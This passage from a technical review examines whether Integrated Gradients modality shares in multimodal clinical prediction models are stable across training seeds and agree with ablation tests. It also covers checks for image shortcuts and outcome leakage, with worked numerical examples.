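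The paper also argues that the attributions of two tree models with identical predictions must converge as the data grow. This fails when features are redundant. If a = b for every patient, one tree can split on feature a and the other on feature b, and adding patients will not make their attributions converge.

### A case where seeds agreed

Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide a counter-example in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*. Unlike the studies above, they compare whole modalities. Their model uses a film's video, audio and transcript to predict activity in 1,000 brain regions of people watching it. They calculated the exact Shapley values of the three modalities for each region.

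Two models with different seeds agreed on the leading modality for 97.2% of the 971 regions that both predicted reasonably well. They agreed even though the modalities were partly redundant. Video alone recovered 71% of the full model's score, and audio alone recovered 76%. Replacing absent modalities with clips from other episodes, instead of average embeddings, left the leading modality unchanged in 98.2% of regions.

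But the seed could have little effect here. Both runs started from the same large pretrained model, and the small set of trainable weights added to it had no effect on its output at the start. The last layer was a regression with a penalty on large weights. Ying and colleagues solved it exactly, so it had one solution, as in the penalised version of the w example. In their larger collection of 261 models, changing the seed added little diversity, while changing the pretrained model or the structure of the last stage added more. Two runs are also too few to estimate how much results vary between seeds.

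Clinical evidence on whole modalities is scarcer and less reassuring. In the hip-fracture study, the standard deviation of the vital signs' share across training runs was about as large as the mean. Golovanevsky and colleagues averaged their accuracy results over ten seeds but did not report the spread of the IG shares.

### Whether adding up steadies the profile

Watson, Apicella, Hwang, Thackshanaramana and their colleagues all compared attributions for single pixels or features. Modality totals could be steadier, because some of the variation cancels in a sum. Suppose a modality has 100 inputs with an average attribution of 0.01 each, and a new seed changes each one independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The total then averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. That is 10% of its average, compared with 100% for each single input.

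Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) found something similar for image regions in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. They averaged attributions within blocks, ranked the blocks and took the median rank over a test set. For photographs of faces, correlations between the block rankings of different models stayed stable across seeds. They argue that averaging within blocks smooths out noise in individual pixels. However, their networks all started from the same pretrained weights, and they used an attribution method other than IG on a single modality.

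Summing attributions within a modality only helps with variation inside that modality. If a note contains both "sepsis" and "septic", one seed may produce a model that uses the first word and another seed a model that uses the second, but the notes' total is the same in both. In the w example, the redundancy is between the notes and the X-ray, and each modality has only one input, so summing changes nothing. Summing also doesn't help if the notes contain 1,000 words and training scales all their attributions up or down together.

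A researcher can investigate why attributions differ between seeds by computing two correlations between runs, one for the individual attributions and one for the modality totals across patients. If the word attributions vary but the modality totals are stable, this suggests redundancy within the notes. If one modality's total rises as another's falls from run to run, the model is probably substituting one modality for the other.

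### Varying the seed, the split and the baseline

If a second team gets a different profile, the cause could be the seed, the training patients or the baseline. Changing one at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Changed | Held fixed | New training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Training patients, test patients, baseline | 10 |
| Training patients | Seed, test patients, baseline | 5 |
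| Baseline | Trained model, test patients | None |

The numbers of runs are only an example. Before starting, the researcher sets aside one group of test patients to use in every analysis, so that profiles don't differ just because the patients do. The researcher also fixes the output, the layer and the number of steps, and decides how far below the best validation AUROC a model may fall and still count as equally good. A researcher who chose this limit after seeing the profiles could set it to exclude inconvenient ones.

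For the first row, Apicella and colleagues recommend recording separate seeds for the starting weights, the data order and dropout. If the shares vary a lot, a few extra runs that change only one of these seeds can locate the cause. Training twice with the same seeds is also worthwhile, because some computations on graphics processors give slightly different results each time. The repeat shows how much variation remains when nothing is changed.

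For the second row, the researcher draws new training and validation sets from the remaining patients. If the baseline were the mean of the training data, it would change with each draw, and differences in the attributions could come from either the baseline or the retrained model. The researcher therefore calculates the mean once and uses it throughout. Some seed effect will remain, because the same seed gives a different order when the patients are different.

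The third row needs no training, so the researcher can try every baseline on all the models from the first two rows. This also shows whether a baseline's effect depends on the seed. If a blurred X-ray baseline lowers the image's share in every run, the effect comes from the baseline rather than a particular seed. If it does so in only half of them, reporting the effect from a single model would mislead. With expected gradients, the researcher can also check whether the result holds when the calculation is repeated on one model with new reference cases.

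Training a large model ten times may take too much compute. Freezing the encoders and retraining only the layers that combine their outputs takes less, but it will miss any competition between modalities during encoder training. The report should list which parts of the model each new seed affected.

### A worked case

Suppose that a team trains a mortality model on notes and vital signs five times. The seed is the only thing that changes, and the AUROCs are nearly equal. These are the notes' shares, with the vital signs getting the rest:

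| Run | Notes share | Leading modality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | Notes |
| 2 | 0.35 | Vital signs |
| 3 | 0.58 | Notes |
| 4 | 0.41 | Vital signs |
| 5 | 0.54 | Notes |

The mean across the five runs is 0.50. The squared deviations from it sum to 0.053, so the standard deviation is √(0.053 / 4) = 0.115 and the standard error of the mean is 0.115 / √5 = 0.051. With only five runs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side of the mean, from about 0.36 to 0.64.

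A team that had stopped after run 1 would have reported that the model relies mostly on the notes, perhaps with a narrow confidence interval. With 2,000 test patients whose individual shares have a standard deviation of 0.2, the usual interval for the average share in run 1 is 0.61 to 0.63. This interval is correct for the model from run 1, but the average shares from the other four runs all fall outside it. Resampling patients measures uncertainty about the patients and does not measure how the share varies between seeds.

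The interval from 0.36 to 0.64 is for the mean over all possible seeds, so more runs will narrow it. With 20 runs and the same standard deviation, it would be about 0.45 to 0.55. That looks like firm evidence of an even split, but single models would still differ as much as before. The team needs a prediction interval to say where the next training run is likely to land, and for these five runs it is roughly 0.15 to 0.85. Both intervals assume that the shares follow a bell curve. If competition pushes each model to one side, with shares such as 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, no model is near the mean and the team should list the runs instead.

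The team can report that the notes led in three of the five runs, and that the data and training procedure don't determine which modality leads. It can't claim that the architecture favours either modality.

### Average profile, ensemble or deployed model

If a hospital uses the model from run 1, the notes share that applies is 0.62, not the average of 0.50. Likewise, a clinician who asks about a prediction needs the attributions from the model that made it, not the patient's attributions averaged across runs. The hospital can say that this version gives the notes the larger share, but the other four runs give it no reason to expect the same of the next version.

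The alternative is to use all five models as an ensemble and average their logits. Because IG is linear, each input's attribution for the ensemble equals the mean of its attributions for the five models, provided they all use the same baseline.

This is true of attributions but not of shares. Take two models and one patient:

| | Notes | Vital signs | Notes share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 75% |
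| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Average of the two shares | | | 47.5% |
| Ensemble | 1.6 | 0.9 | 64% |

The ensemble's share is closer to that of model 1, whose output moved further from the baseline. Absolute shares can differ more, because attributions with opposite signs cancel in the ensemble. For example, a word with an attribution of +1 in one model and −1 in the other adds 1 to the average of the absolute sums but has an attribution of 0 in the ensemble.

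How to compute the attributions also depends on how the ensemble combines its members. If it averages probabilities, the researcher has to average attributions of the probabilities, not of the logits. If it takes a majority vote, IG doesn't work, because a vote count changes in jumps and its gradient is zero between them.

An ensemble can make the behaviour itself steadier, which averaging the profiles can't do. Suppose the five shares in the worked case were values of w in the model w·a + (1 − w)·b. If the second modality's finding is absent, the single models give outputs between 0.35 and 0.62, depending on which one the hospital installed. The ensemble gives 0.50, and another ensemble of five would probably give a similar output. An ensemble of five needs five times as much computation for every prediction as a single model.

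However, small ensembles may not be enough to make attributions consistent. Watson and colleagues found that an ensemble of three networks raised accuracy on the chest X-rays from about 76% to 81% but barely changed the consistency of SHAP values, which was 0.337 for the ensemble and 0.333 for a single network. Their measure is sensitive to any systematic difference in SHAP values, so the differences may have shrunk without changing the score.

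When a study reports an average over runs, Apicella and colleagues advise also reporting the standard deviation across models, or how often each feature ranks near the top. They also suggest marking cases as uncertain when good models disagree on them. For modality shares, this means showing the spread for each patient as well as for the whole group, because the group average can look stable even when the modality with the larger share changes between runs for individual patients.

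The seed becomes a practical problem when a hospital routinely retrains its model, because the attribution share shown to clinicians could drop from 62% to 35% even if the patients and the accuracy stay the same. Starting the new training from the old model's weights makes such a shift less likely. In the example with a = b, weights that start at 0.7 and 0.3 already fit the data, so they stay there.

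## Comparing the shares with what happens when a modality is removed

An importance profile can stay the same across seeds and still give the wrong idea of what a model would do without one of its modalities. Ablation checks this directly by removing the modality and recording how the output or performance changes. The easiest versions edit the trained model's input, and the most laborious one trains a new model.

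A comparison between IG shares and the effect of removing a modality should use the same model output and the same patients for both. Replacing the removed modality with its IG baseline at least once also helps, because then a disagreement can't come from different reference inputs.

### Replacing a modality with its mean

The quickest test is to replace a modality with its average over the training patients and run the model again. One extra run per patient gives the output change, and comparing the AUROC before and after gives the performance loss. Both are worth recording because a large output change can leave the AUROC the same. For example, if removing the notes lowers every patient's logit by 1, the patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

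Some studies convert the output changes to percentages. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Phyllodes Tumor Classification from Ultrasound and Clinical Data* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant. The researchers set each modality to zero in turn, recorded how far the predicted probability moved, and divided each change by the sum of the two. Ultrasound accounted for 63% and the clinical data for 37%. This division puts the results in the same form as attribution shares, but it removes the size of the effect. Changes of 0.63 and 0.37 percentage points would give the same split as changes of 63 and 37 points.

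The main weakness of this test, as with a mean baseline, is that an average may not resemble any patient. For example, a yes/no column might average 0.3. A large loss may therefore come partly from the model's response to an unusual input, not only from the missing information.

### Swapping a modality between patients

A swap exchanges one modality between patients, such as only their X-rays. It applies the scrambling used in Fisher and colleagues' model reliance measure to a whole modality. The model still receives real images, whereas an average of many X-rays is not a real image. The Perceptual Score, which Hasić and colleagues list among earlier methods, measures how much performance drops after such swaps.

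But after a swap between patients, the X-ray no longer matches either the outcome or the patient's other data. A report of clear lungs may be paired with an image of severe pneumonia, or an 80-year-old's notes with a 20-year-old's X-ray.

A small example shows how the mismatch can produce a loss by itself. Let n be a finding in the notes and x the same finding on the X-ray. They agree for every patient, half of the patients have both, and exactly those patients die. The model is

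F = n + 5(n − x)²

For every real patient the last term is zero, so the output is n and the AUROC is 1. After a swap, half of the patients have an X-ray that contradicts their notes, which adds 5 to their output. The patients who died now score 1 or 6, and the survivors score 0 or 5. The AUROC falls to 0.75 because survivors who score 5 rank above patients who died but score 1. The entire drop comes from combinations of X-ray and notes that don't occur in the data.

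One remedy is to swap X-rays only between patients with similar notes. In the example, patients with the same notes have the same X-ray finding, so the swap changes nothing and the loss is zero. This restricted swap measures only what the X-ray adds for a model that already has the notes. To measure the effect of both together, the researcher can take the notes and the X-ray from the same donor, which keeps the link between them.

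### Occluding parts of a modality

Occlusion hides one part of an input at a time, such as a patch of the image or a word of the report. In *What are you looking at?*, Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025) adapted occlusion into a measure for whole modalities. For each patient, they hid every part in turn, recorded the absolute change in the model's outputs, and added up the changes within each modality. They then averaged these sums over the patients and divided each modality's average by the total for both modalities.

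They tested models on three tasks: detecting chest diseases from an X-ray and its report, detecting eye diseases from a retinal photograph and seven items of patient information, and predicting relapse of head and neck cancer from a CT scan and nine items of patient information. The table lists the occlusion shares alongside the performance of models trained on both modalities or only one. Performance is measured by AUROC for the first two tasks and by the C-index for the third.

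| Task | Image network + other network | Image share | Both | Image alone | Other data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | ResNet + Llama 2 | 18% | 0.927 | 0.677 | 0.941 |
| Chest | Vision transformer + Llama 2 | 13% | 0.966 | 0.629 | 0.941 |
| Chest | ResNet + small network | 59% | 0.892 | 0.677 | 0.921 |
| Chest | Vision transformer + small network | 2% | 0.904 | 0.629 | 0.921 |
| Eye | ResNet + small network | 92% | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.669 |
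| Eye | Vision transformer + small network | 67% | 0.798 | 0.724 | 0.669 |
| Head and neck | ResNet + small network | 65% | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.572 |
| Head and neck | Vision transformer + small network | 0% | 0.605 | 0.678 | 0.572 |

Gapp and colleagues describe the rows with 2% and 0% as unimodal collapse, meaning that the model uses one modality and ignores the other. They also suggest that modalities with larger shares tend to perform better alone, which holds in six of the eight rows. One exception is the head and neck model, where the vision transformer ignored the scan and relied on the weaker modality, even though a model with only the scan did better (0.678) than the combined model (0.605). The other is the third chest model, where the image had 59% of the influence but the report alone gave a better result than the two together.

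The size of the hidden parts affects the shares. If the patches are tiny, hiding any one of them barely changes the model's output, and the image's share comes out too low. For the CT scans, the researchers had to use blocks half as long as the scan in each dimension, because smaller ones didn't hide enough of the tumour. Occlusion can also miss repeated information. If a report mentions pneumonia twice, hiding only one mention may not change the output. A share of zero should therefore be checked by removing the whole modality at once.

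Hidden parts need a replacement too, and Gapp and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement can be unlike the training data. They filled hidden image patches with the average pixel value of the same image. For yes/no items, they recommend using two columns, with yes as (1, 0), no as (0, 1) and hidden as (0, 0), so that the model can't confuse a hidden item with either answer.

### Using a model trained to accept gaps

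The model's own code for a missing modality is a safer replacement if the training data included cases with missing modalities. Developers can create such cases by hiding modalities at random during training, a technique called modality dropout. Removing a modality from a model trained on such cases should measure the effect of the lost information with less interference from inputs unlike those it was trained on.

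Hooman and colleagues show what can happen otherwise. They trained their intensive-care model only on stays with all three modalities, then masked some of them at test time by switching off every part of the network that used them. These are the AUROCs for death in intensive care:

| Available | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hourly record, notes and X-ray | 0.80 |
| Hourly record and notes | 0.74 |
| Hourly record and X-ray | 0.70 |
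| Hourly record only | 0.76 |

Removing the notes lowers the score by 0.10, but removing both the notes and the X-ray lowers it by only 0.04. A likely reason is that the parts of the network that combine the hourly record with the X-ray never had to work without the notes. If so, the drop of 0.10 overstates how much information the notes held. A misleading X-ray is a much less likely explanation, because the X-ray alone reached 0.65.

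An average loss can also hide a large effect on a single condition. In the same study's model for 25 conditions, masking the notes lowered the average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.68. The study also reports the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. For stroke and related conditions, masking the notes lowered this score from 0.61 to 0.12, while masking the X-ray lowered it only to 0.60.

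Unfamiliar inputs don't always do this much harm. The model in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* predicts whether mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's disease. Its AUROC, averaged over every combination of one to four hidden modalities, was 0.881 with simple mean replacement. The other four ways of handling missing modalities reached at most 0.897, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

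Training with gaps doesn't make a missing modality neutral, though. The model learns a placeholder for it, and the placeholder affects the output. When all four modalities were hidden, they still received 28% to 45% of the absolute attribution. (With mean replacement the figure was zero if the reference was also the mean, but only because the two inputs were then identical.)

Some models go further and estimate the missing data. *CERD* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs each missing modality from the ones the patient has. Removing a brain scan from such a model's input takes away only the information that the other data can't predict, so the test is a poor measure of how much the model uses the scan when it is available.

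### Retraining without the modality

The test that takes the most computation is to train a new model without the modality and measure the retraining loss. Inputs that lack the modality are familiar to the new model because it was trained only on such inputs, but the result is weak evidence about the model already in use.

Random variation between training runs can easily hide a small drop in AUROC. Suppose the AUROC varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. With five runs of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.01 × √(2/5) = 0.006, so a drop of 0.005 could be chance. With 20 runs of each, the standard error is still 0.003. Both versions also need to use the same patients, because a model without X-rays can learn from patients who never had one, and the larger training set may make up for the missing images.

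Researchers also use retraining to test attribution methods. They delete the inputs a method ranks highest, retrain the model, and measure how much performance falls. Wan and colleagues cite a benchmark of this kind in which many common methods ranked inputs no better than chance.

### Why removal effects don't add up

For a patient with n = v = 1, the output of F = n + v + 2nv is 4. Removing either modality lowers it by 3, so the two effects total 6, more than the whole output.

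The decomposition that Hasić and colleagues use explains the extra 2. Each modality has a main effect of 1, which is the change from adding it alone, and the rest is the interaction:

interaction = F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0) = 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2

Removing the notes takes away their main effect and the entire interaction, which makes 1 + 2 = 3, and removing the vital signs does the same. Adding the two removal effects therefore counts the interaction twice, whereas the IG attributions count it once. For any model with two modalities,

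sum of removal effects = total change in output + interaction

If the modalities are redundant, the interaction is negative. In the capped pneumonia model, where either finding alone is enough, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the removal effects sum to 1 − 1 = 0. Four runs of the model (with both modalities, with each alone and with neither) can distinguish the two situations.

*DT-ICU* (2026) removed modalities one by one from an intensive-care model. Removing the record of procedures lowered recall (the share of positive cases that the model finds) by 0.30. Removing charted measurements, dates, diagnoses or demographics had minimal effect, and the paper infers that the model uses these mainly through interactions with other modalities. But if the model needed a diagnosis and a procedure together, removing the diagnosis alone would lower performance. The minimal effects are better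 evidence that other inputs can stand in for these modalities, or that the model hardly uses them.

Removing modalities in pairs can separate those explanations, but only when there are at least three modalities. *Loud or Silent?* (2026) points out that with two, removing one is the same as using the other alone. Its three-modality example uses heart ultrasound, an ECG and simulated laboratory results. The average error was 9.7 with ultrasound alone, 12.9 with the ECG alone and 13.4 with the laboratory results alone. It was about 8.3 when ultrasound was paired with either of the others, and 11.3 for the ECG with the laboratory results. So it makes little difference which weaker input accompanies the ultrasound, and neither can replace it.

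### InterSHAP and tests with a known answer

*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, by Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, introduced InterSHAP, the method that Swift and colleagues applied to brain tumours. InterSHAP measures interactions as a percentage of a model's behaviour. It averages over the patients each modality's own effect and each interaction between two modalities, takes absolute values, and divides the sum of the interactions by the sum of all the effects and interactions. For F = n + v + 2nv and the patient above, the result is 2 / (1 + 1 + 2) = 50%.

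To test InterSHAP, the researchers made artificial datasets of 20,000 cases. In one, a single modality held all the information. In another, the answer followed the XOR rule, which gives "yes" if exactly one of two signals is present. Neither signal predicts the answer by itself, so a model has to combine them. The researchers ran InterSHAP on the rule itself and on a neural network trained on the data.

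| Dataset | Rule itself | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One modality has all the information | 0% | 0.2% |
| Only the combination is informative | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| Both modalities have the same information | Not tested | 38.6% |
| No information at all | Not tested | 57.8% |

The first two rows match what the method should find. The third looks odd, since a model doesn't have to combine two copies of the same information. But the capped pneumonia model, with main effects of 1 and 1 and an interaction of −1, has an InterSHAP value of 1/3 because InterSHAP uses the interaction's absolute value. Modalities that can replace each other may therefore look as if they need each other, so a report should give the interaction with its sign. The last row shows that a model can combine its inputs heavily and still learn nothing useful.

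The percentage for the combined dataset fell to 88.8% with three modalities and 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues attribute this to their version of XOR becoming easier to solve from only some of the modalities, and to the networks learning it less well. They can't rule out that InterSHAP itself contributes, because it only measures interactions between pairs. On MIMIC-III, interactions made up 11% to 12% of the behaviour of two mortality models that used vital signs and patient details.

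Hasić and colleagues tested modality shares more directly. In addition to their digit classifier that used only the image, they trained one that used only the text. They then counted how often, in 100 cases, each method gave the larger share to the modality the classifier used.

| Method | Image-only classifier | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 94% | 12% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40% |
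| MM-SHAP | 28% | 97% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% |
| Hasić and colleagues' method | 100% | 100% |

Input × Gradient, which multiplies each input by the gradient at the patient's own data, gave the image an average of 77% of the attribution in the classifier that used only the text. The two methods that were always right both replace whole modalities, while the other three add up scores for words and parts of the image. The test didn't include IG, but IG shares also add up many small attributions, so they could have the same bias. Anyone who reports IG shares can repeat the test with little effort by training a model on data in which only one modality predicts the outcome.

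### Whether removal finds the right modality

Removal effects aren't a perfect standard either. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026), in *BioSync*, studied a small model that combines heart, brain, activity and speech data from wearable sensors. They used simulated patients, so they knew how strong the signal in each modality was. The model's attention weights, which people often read as importance, were almost uniform, averaging between 0.249 and 0.251 in seven scenarios (0.250 would be exactly equal).

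Replacing one modality at a time with its mean gave much more varied results, from a gain of 0.002 in AUROC to a loss of 0.041. The ranking of these losses had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the ranking of the attention weights. Its correlation with the true signal strength was higher but still moderate, averaging 0.37 and ranging from −0.10 to 0.85 between scenarios. The correlation was highest when speech contained no signal, which made the lowest-ranked modality easy to identify. With 360 simulated patients, losses of 0.01 or 0.02 are hard to rank. In several scenarios the modalities also reflected the same underlying illness, so the other three could partly make up for whichever one was missing.

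The effect of removing a modality also depends on the model. In another scenario, the outcome depended on the product of a heart signal and a brain signal, and weakly on activity and speech. Removing the heart data lowered BioSync's AUROC by 0.074. It didn't lower the AUROC of logistic regression, which used the same 360 patients but can't multiply its inputs.

In *CERD*, three methods ranked brain MRI first for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, and ranked behaviour and environment first for grading attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. One set of scores came from CERD itself. The other two were Shapley values for separately trained models, a simple neural network and a set of decision trees. The agreement is good evidence that these modalities are informative in the two datasets, but weaker evidence that CERD's scores show which modalities CERD relies on, because neither of the other methods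 examined that model.

CERD's scores may also misstate how much the model relies on each modality. CERD assigns credit to prediction branches that each read the features of one modality, a pair or all of them, but attention layers have already mixed information between the modalities, so the "MRI" branch may be using genetic data. A direct test would be to mask each modality and compare the drop in performance with its score. Wan and colleagues did mask modalities one at a time and found that each one's score fell, for example from 27.5% to 16.8% for genetics. But the model's formula lowers the weight of reconstructed data, which could account for much of this fall.

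Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, tested 16 heatmap methods, including IG, on a network that grades brain tumours from four types of MRI image. They set every combination of image types to zero and calculated each type's Shapley value from the accuracy. They then added up the positive attributions for each type and compared the resulting ranking with the Shapley ranking. IG had an average rank correlation of 0.73, which means that on average it put slightly less than one of the six pairs of image types in the wrong order. The standard deviation was 0.39, so some rankings were much worse.

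Even so, Jin and colleagues concluded that all 16 methods failed clinical requirements, because the maps were poor at finer detail. They trained a second network on artificial tumours and confirmed that it used only one of the four image types. Only 22% of IG's positive attribution on that type fell inside the tumour. On real patients, the maps for correct and incorrect predictions were too similar for a doctor to spot errors by judging whether a map looked sensible. A profile can therefore rank modalities fairly well even when its heatmaps highlight the wrong places.

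*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) describes a similar result by Neo and colleagues for general models of images and text. Recognition worsened more after removing the parts of an image that showed the object than after removing the parts that IG ranked highest.

### Reading agreements and conflicts

The combination of share and removal effect narrows down the possible explanations, and each combination calls for a different follow-up.

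| IG share | Loss on removal | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Small | Another modality has the same information; the modality shifts all outputs alike; many small attributions inflate an absolute share | Remove it together with each other modality; compare output change with performance loss; recalculate the signed share |
| Low | Large | The replacement is unlike the training data; the modality matters through an interaction; opposite attributions cancel; the IG baseline is close to the patient's data | Try a more realistic replacement; calculate the interaction from four runs; recalculate the absolute share; change the baseline |
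| High | Large | The model depends on the modality, for good or bad reasons | Find out which words, pixels or hours are responsible; retrain without the modality |
| Low | Small | The model ignores the modality; it is redundant; it matters only for a few patients | Remove it in pairs; repeat the test for each subgroup and outcome; train a model on the modality alone |

The two collapsed models of Gapp and colleagues illustrate why the last row needs a follow-up. The image had almost no effect on either model's output. This did little harm for the chest X-rays, because the image was a poor predictor compared with the report. For head and neck cancer, training a model on the scan alone showed that the combined model was barely using its better predictor, the scan.

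"High" and "large" need to be defined before the analysis starts. A share could count as high if it exceeds an equal split among the modalities, and a loss could count as large if its 95% interval lies entirely above the smallest loss that would matter for the decision. If the test set includes few deaths, that interval can be wide, and "no significant loss" may only mean that the test set was too small to detect one.

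Suppose that a mortality model gives the notes 50% of the attribution, the X-ray 30% and the vital signs 20%. Replacing each with its IG baseline has these effects:

| Removed | Loss in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Notes | 0.01 |
| X-ray | 0.01 |
| Vital signs | 0.05 |
| Notes and X-ray | 0.12 |

The notes have a high attribution share, but removing them alone lowers performance only slightly. Removing both the notes and the X-ray lowers it by six times the sum of the two separate losses. This means each can largely replace the other, so the hospital can cope when one is missing but not when both are.

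The vital signs have a low share, yet removing them causes a larger loss than removing any other single modality. Their baseline sets every hour to the cohort mean, and no real patient is that steady. If the researcher replaces this baseline with real records from patients of average risk and the loss shrinks to 0.02, the flat record probably caused much of the original loss. If the loss stays at 0.05, an interaction with the other modalities becomes more plausible, and running the model with only the vital signs and then with no modalities would show how large it is.

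## Checking for shortcuts, leaked outcomes and missing data

A model may be using a modality for a bad reason even if the modality has a large share in every training run and removing it causes a large loss. The share measures how much of the output came through the modality, not which information in it the model used. Let x be 1 if an X-ray shows a pneumonia finding, s be 1 if it has a hospital's stamp in its corner, and n be 1 if the notes contain a finding, with each 0 otherwise. For a patient with all three and a baseline of 0, the X-ray's share is 50% in both F = n + x and F = n + s, and removing the X-ray lowers both outputs by 1.

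### Scanner and hospital marks

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that will not hold when the model is used. *ShortKit-ML* cites earlier work in which the model of scanner strongly predicted whether an image was labelled as a hip fracture. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the chest drain as a typical shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung. Doctors insert the drain after finding the collapse, so a model that relies on drains can miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

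A shortcut in the image usually raises the image's share of the attribution, but so does a real finding. If the baseline contains the same mark in the same place, Integrated Gradients assigns those pixels zero attribution and doesn't reveal the shortcut.

Attributions within the modality can separate the two explanations if the mark has a fixed place. The researcher adds up the attributions for the lungs, the heart and the image border separately, and checks whether the border's total is large. In *Mask of Truth*, SHAP maps showed that a model used pacemakers to detect enlarged hearts, although it also used the heart itself. The ink marks in the renal cancer study were found the same way. But noise from a particular scanner covers the whole image, and *Mask of Truth* warns that SHAP may miss it. In the same paper, SHAP maps of images with the heart removed highlighted places near the edge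 for no apparent reason.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues compare three models to look for shortcuts that people can't see. The first is the model being audited, the second predicts the same disease but was trained on data in which men and women had similar disease rates, and the third predicts the patient's sex. For each model, the researchers rank the regions of the image by attribution. If the audited model's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the second model's ranking is, the audited model may be using sex as a shortcut. They tried this on chest X-rays and brain MRI scans. An auditor could replace the sex predictor with a model that predicts which scanner was used, but the method only tests attributes that somebody has recorded and thought to check.

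Researchers can hold out a hospital without suspecting a specific shortcut. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a model can read a hospital code stamped on every image and still do well on new patients from the same institution. At a hospital without stamps, s = 0 for every patient, so the X-ray's share falls to 0% in F = n + s but remains 50% in F = n + x for patients with both findings.

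A change in performance at the new hospital is harder to interpret. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two image networks on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. On the eight findings that the original hospital and Stanford shared, the convolutional network's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. On ten findings, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the original ones from reports. Performance could therefore rise at a new hospital even if the model relied on a shortcut.

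At Stanford, the network also detected only 0.8% of the cases of fluid in the lungs, down from 42.4% at the training hospital, because its decision threshold no longer suited the new images. The AUROC did not reflect this serious failure because the network still ranked those patients well. A site test should therefore check the AUROC, the performance at the threshold in use, and the profile.

### Whether attribution maps reveal an unknown shortcut

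A researcher who looks within a modality has to recognise the shortcut on sight. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by adding shortcuts to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. For example, they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a network to estimate the stage of bone growth. They trained other networks on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background.

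To check whether a network relied on the shortcut, the researchers added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the shortcut's class. They classified networks as relying on the shortcut if predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if they switched less than 10% of the time.

They then compared attribution maps on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. On tagged hand X-rays, IG highlighted the tag for the network that relied on it, and those maps scored 0.67 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. But a normal network's maps scored 0.46 against the same ideal map, so IG partly highlighted the tag even when the network barely used it. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ may contribute to such false alarms because it is large for a bright tag on a black baseline.

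On images without the tag, the two networks' IG maps had a similarity of only 0.35. Adebayo and colleagues still concluded that the maps would not alert a user who didn't know about the tag. Comparing two networks' maps helps little unless one network is known not to rely on the tag, and retraining with a new seed also changes the maps. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it, even to someone looking for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods can detect unknown shortcuts, but its evaluation also compares models with and without the shortcut, and a hospital usually has only one model.

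Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). The median rating for a classifier with a shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with gradient maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. It fell to 2 only when participants had been warned and saw results from a method that tests concepts named in advance. The user study didn't include IG.

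Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a sensible-looking map means that a finding is correct, which is closer to everyday use. For each X-ray, they measured how strongly the attribution was concentrated on the chest. For the convolutional network, the table gives the probability that a correct positive finding scored higher on this measure than a false one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Test site | Concentration on the chest | Model's own confidence |
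|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

These maps came from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients of an inner layer. Expected gradients showed a similar pattern on smaller samples, with values of 0.454 at the training hospital and 0.556 in Hanoi. Adding the Grad-CAM score to an error detector based on confidence lowered its performance in Hanoi by 0.023, because predictions with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often at the training hospital. For both networks and all sites, the confidence intervals ruled out a gain above 0.011. The evidence for false findings was also usually inside the chest, so a plausible location was little indication that a finding was correct.

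### Notes and codes written after the outcome

A discharge summary describes the whole stay, including how it ended. A model that predicts death in hospital from the summary can learn to rely on words such as "expired". This is outcome leakage, where the input contains information that didn't exist at the time of the prediction. In *PiCME*, discharge summaries had the largest share for death in hospital, although Golovanevsky and colleagues define the task on the first 48 hours of intensive care.

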